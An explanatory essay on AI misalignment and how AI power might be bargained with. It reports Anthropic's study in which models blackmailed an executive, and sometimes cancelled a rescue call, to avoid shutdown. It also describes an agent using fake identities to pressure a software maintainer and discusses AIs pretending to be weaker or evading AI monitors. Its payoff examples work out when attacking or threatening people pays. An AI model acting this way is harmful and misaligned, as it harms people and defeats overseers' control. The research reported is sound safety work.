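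The workers had protections that people hired by a misaligned AI would lack. Andon Labs formally employed them, with guaranteed pay and full legal rights. A monitoring system also alerted the company when Luna broke its rules. Luna couldn't withhold wages or stop anyone from leaving, so the experiment can't show whether it would have used those powers. Even so, one employee, Felix Carson, told TIME that he disliked working under an AI and was there because he needed a job.

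### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI models would threaten people if given something to threaten them with. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In the main version, the model's instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal, and that an executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it. They also showed that the executive was having an affair, though nobody told the model to use this information.

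Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. These were the rates for five of them.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Other models blackmailed the executive much less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini frequently misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

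The models often described the threat as a means to an end. Some wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, because it seemed the best way to prevent the shutdown. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room that was becoming deadly, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs.

Either the threat of replacement or the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans could alone be enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. Without either, the behaviour largely disappeared. Instructions not to harm people or use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was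 real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested.

The experiment used a small set of emails containing a secret, a deadline and a motive, and the model had few ways to avoid being replaced other than blackmail. The results can show that a model will use a threat in these conditions without anyone suggesting it, but the rates don't estimate how often AI systems blackmail people at work. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

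The scenario also removes the usual reasons not to make threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in operation is worth 100 to an AI. If it expects to be shut down that afternoon unless blackmail works, obedience is worth nothing, and blackmail with a 10% chance of success is worth 10. If it instead expects to stay in operation, and blackmail has a 10% chance of gaining it an extra 20 but would otherwise get it shut down, blackmail is worth 12 and doing nothing is worth 100. So even an AI that gave people no weight might threaten them only when it expected to be shut down.

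A follow-up study, *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), supports the idea that alternatives matter. Francesca Gomez tested ten models on the same kind of scenario. Without safeguards, they used blackmail in 39% of runs on average. When they could report their concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%. In the example above, a complaint with a 30% chance of preventing the shutdown would be worth 30, three times as much as blackmail. But the models may not have compared their prospects this way. They may have followed an approved procedure just because one was available, as a model trained to follow instructions would.

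### Newer models and a software maintainer

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in the original test. This is good evidence that training can remove a specific behaviour. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because the scenario is now famous and Claude Opus 4 had already behaved much better when its output described the situation as a test. If a model refuses to make threats because of its training, we also learn little about whether making threats would benefit it.

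Tests in less familiar settings are therefore useful. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests in which an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. An AI needs the maintainer's permission to get a change accepted, much as it might need a government's permission to get more electricity.

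Unlike the blackmail, this kind of pressure doesn't require the agent to know a secret about the maintainer. It also goes further than Luna's silence about being an AI, because the agent poses as other people, which can make a refusal look more unpopular or damaging than it is. A person would have to write every message and remember who had said what, but an AI could do this with very little effort. The runs show that an agent can adopt this tactic in a test, but not how often agents do so in ordinary use, or whether it would work on a maintainer who could check that each account belonged to a different person.

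## Could law and binding agreements make trade the better choice for an AI?

In Francesca Gomez's tests, AI models almost stopped using blackmail once they could ask for an independent review. Legal rights might have a similar effect on more capable AIs, because an AI that benefits from the law has something to lose by breaking it.

Today an AI is property, so its owner can delete it, retrain it or keep whatever it earns. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this makes conflict likely once AIs have their own goals and some chance of escaping control. A company gains by replacing a misaligned AI with one that serves it better, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Because police and governments would side with the company, the AI also has a reason to disable them.

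### The game before and after rights

Salib and Goldstein model people and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or hold back. Attacking means trying to permanently end the other side's power. For people, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoff numbers in their model are illustrative.

| What happens | Payoffs without rights (AI, people) | Payoffs with rights (AI, people) |
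|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Only people attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, people and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, instead of the 3,000 each would get if both held back.

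Threats of punishment don't deter the AI from fighting people, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight wouldn't prevent conflict either, because the loser would have no court to enforce it.

A law against deleting AIs might work, but only if there were enough to divide for both sides to prefer the arrangement. Suppose an AI still had to work for people, and the two sides had 5,000 units of value to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people satisfies both. With only 3,999, no split would. Any gain for the AI would also reduce people's share, so the AI might expect them to repeal the law.

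Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power. Each deal would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. In their example, a completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. A side that cheats would get 5 and leave the other with nothing, but a court would make it pay compensation that reduces its gain to 2, so both sides keep their word. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

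### How much trade would be enough?

That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean more exchanges are needed, but if the AI discounts the future enough, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. If δ is the AI's discount factor from one exchange to the next, the series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would meet this condition if it valued next year's gains at more than about 80% of this year's. One that traded once a year would have to value them at more than 99.94%. So a small amount of trade might not prevent conflict even if it could last forever.

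Salib and Goldstein accept that their result also depends on trade having no known end date. Suppose both sides know that robots will replace human workers after the ten-thousandth exchange. At that last exchange, trading is worth 3 and a surprise attack is worth 5,000, so each side expects the other to attack. Each then does better by attacking one exchange earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first exchange.

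Even if AIs have rights, an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking too. If it expects to gain 5,001 from trade, it will attack if it thinks the chance of people attacking is above about one in a thousand. If it expects to gain 6,000, that threshold rises to one in two, and at 10,000 to about five in six. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights early, while AIs are too weak to demand them, as a sacrifice that shows people mean to trade.

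Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to stop needing the other. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein mention as a possible case of a country attacking before a rival grew too strong.

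Their argument excludes AIs that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trading with them. If the first candidates for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think this exception is narrow, partly because they accept Smith's argument that scarce computing power could keep human work valuable. Like Smith, they don't apply that argument to an AI that is short of energy.

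### A paperclip maximiser that obeys the law

Barnett also proposes letting AIs own property and trade, and gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it tried theft or fraud, people might lock it up or switch it off, and it would make no more paperclips. If it could own property, it could buy or make them openly.

In an invented example, an AI with property rights can make 1,000 paperclips a year for ten years by honest trade. A theft would bring 3,000 more, with a 40% chance that people catch the AI and leave it with nothing. Stealing is worth 7,800 paperclips on average, and honesty is worth 10,000. Without property rights, the AI might make only 100 a year in secret, so honesty would be worth 1,000 and stealing 2,400. The theft and the penalty are the same in both cases, but the AI with rights has more to lose. But if its chance of getting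 caught fell to 20%, stealing would be worth 10,400, and it would steal even with rights.

A critic of Barnett similarly argues that property would let the AI make more paperclips, but that property and a secretly started pandemic might let it make even more. Barnett replies that people mostly avoid cheating because it rarely benefits them, and that institutions adapt when it does, as schools may have to now that students cheat with ChatGPT. But schools can survive a few years of cheating while they change their exams, whereas a society might not survive a pandemic long enough to adapt.

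### Would AIs need the same law among themselves?

Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs value than about whether AIs and people accept the same law. As Mohseni notes, Hanson expects people to live on what they own. Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have little work to offer, so they care most about whether the country respects their property. Hanson hopes AIs would use one legal system to keep the peace among themselves and with people. Barnett adds that AIs might protect weaker parties because they will one day be weaker than newer models.

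Even an indifferent AI has an instrumental reason to respect people's property if taking it would make other AIs fear for their own. History offers some support. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders couldn't recover their money from merchants in its prisons, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. But the Inquisition carried on despite the damage to trade. AIs could limit such damage more easily than the Inquisition could, because a rule that only AIs may own land is clear enough to reassure every AI. An AI would also have little reason to fear becoming the weaker party if it could upgrade itself or if its successors shared its goal.

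### Why a growing power can't make a believable promise

Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Fighting would get each side 40% of the original resources on average, so both prefer an equal split.

Suppose, however, that the AI will have a 90% chance of winning from next year. War would then be worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people, so the AI would accept nothing less than 72%, leaving people at most 28%. Keeping the peace would give people 50% this year instead of 40%, but in every later year they would get at least 12 percentage points less than if they had fought now. They would therefore do better to fight now. The AI could prevent this by promising to keep the equal split, if people believed it, but by next year it could get at least 22 points more by threatening war. People therefore have reason to doubt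 the promise even if the AI fully intends to keep it today, which is known as the commitment problem.

Mohseni reports that Goldstein, in separate work on war between people and AI, considers both commitment problems and information failures unusually likely. AI abilities can jump suddenly with a new model, and neither side can easily measure the other's strength.

An agreement can also avoid war without being good for people. Barnett's critic points out that as AIs stand to lose less from a war, they need to offer people less to avoid it. Eventually they might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides could still prefer that to fighting.

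Instead of fighting, people could stop development while they still can. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the earlier example with equal bargaining power, people have 18% of all resources and a payoff of 0.84, and the AI produces 82. Suppose the next AI would be ten times as capable but would reduce people's payoff to 0.53. People would halt development to keep their 0.84. If the next AI left them 20% of resources, however, their payoff would be 0.86 and the AI would produce 800. A binding promise of 20% would therefore give people a reason to continue and leave both sides better off. Mohseni advises creating such a promise early, because a later one would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power and would have to bind an AI that might outwit its enforcers.

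The model assumes that people can act together to halt development, which competing companies and countries may fail to do. They would also need to know when to halt. If they halt every AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by pretending to be weaker, unless it would lose too much by pretending or testers are likely to notice. Mohseni finds that this applies even to AIs that care about people, as long as they value continuing, so pretending wouldn't prove that an AI had bad intentions.

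### Paying early AIs to cooperate

An AI with little chance of taking over has less reason to wait for better terms. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. They imagine a laboratory in March 2028 whose AI has automated software engineering. Its safety team can't tell whether the AI is scheming. The laboratory could pay such an AI to admit its real goals and help guard against more dangerous successors. Shlegeris acknowledges in *Linkpost* (2025) that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse.

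Suppose a takeover would be worth 1,000 to the AI and has a 2% chance of success. The attempt has an expected value of 20, so the AI would accept an offer of 50 if it thought it had more than a 40% chance of being paid. If its chance of a takeover were 50%, the payment would have to be more than 500 even if the AI trusted people completely. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests giving the AI a demonstrably private place to think, because an AI that feared discovery might not dare to consider the offer.

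The AI would have reason to doubt it would be paid. Once it had confessed, it would have nothing left to bargain with. It couldn't sue, and the company could retrain it until it no longer wanted what it had asked for. Developers also test AIs with invented situations, including the emails in the blackmail experiment, so the offer might be another test. People would have reason to doubt the confession too, because an AI with no hidden goals could invent some to collect the payment.

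A company could give the money to an independent foundation that looks after AIs' interests. The AI would then have to trust the foundation's trustees more than the company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. It builds on Redwood's proposal and on Lukas Finnveden's notes about cooperating with unaligned AIs. An offer of an hour of computing time tonight requires much less trust than an offer of a share of the economy in 2050, but an AI that cares mainly about the distant future may want only the share of the economy.

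### Would property rights help an AI become independent?

An AI that could keep its earnings from trade could spend them on chips, robots, political influence or weapons that would make trading with humans unnecessary.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack them if it had no rights. In their model, rights make a conflict less likely and at worst delay it, though they admit that a delay could make the conflict worse for people if the AI used the time to become unbeatable. How much that risk matters depends on how likely a conflict would be without rights. Suppose people would win half of early conflicts but none of the later ones, and that granting rights leaves a 20% chance of a later conflict. If an early conflict would be 90% likely without rights, granting them cuts people's chance of defeat from 45% to 20%. If it would be only 30% likely, because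 people could keep control of AIs for a long time, granting rights raises that chance from 15% to 20%.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to limit the danger. AIs would have to record how they used computing power. They could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because many violations would do no immediate harm. Another rule might stop AIs from improving at tasks that people still do better. Those tasks are mostly physical, so the rule would have to cover robotics. It would also have to bind human companies, which could otherwise build the robots and sell them to AIs.

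They expect that people could still withdraw the rights after a serious attack. That makes granting them early less risky for people, but it also makes the rights less valuable to an AI, which might worry that people would punish every AI for what one had done.

### Who enforces the law once people cannot?

Courts can make a company pay because the police are stronger than the company. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply in Cherokee territory, but the Cherokee had no such force to back the ruling. The federal government pressed ahead with removal, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee out. Meanwhile, Georgia's courts kept protecting settlers' property from other settlers, but they did not protect the weaker Cherokee.

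People could keep some force in reserve. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which might hurt AIs far more than people. The system would have to survive an AI's attempts to disable it, and it would no longer work as a threat once the AI had enough chips or could rebuild the factories quickly.

Mohseni argues that after people lose their leverage, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI could enforce the law. An AI might punish a rival for taking people's land, since the land would make the rival stronger, but it could also agree to divide the land with that rival. If neither AI cared about people, people's property would be safe only while the AIs gained more from protecting it than from dividing it.

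Competition among AIs could also make good behaviour rarer without any of them planning it. In another of Mohseni's models, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave 10% of their resources to people and the others leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the offenders and take 30% of what those caught have, offenders lose 15% on average. That is more than the 10% they keep by offending, so they die out. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss is 9%, and the offenders spread.

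If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as more of the monitors are offenders. With the original figures, offenders take over once they make up more than a third of all AIs. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Human monitors would meet that condition, but the AIs would be better at hiding offences than the humans would be at finding them.
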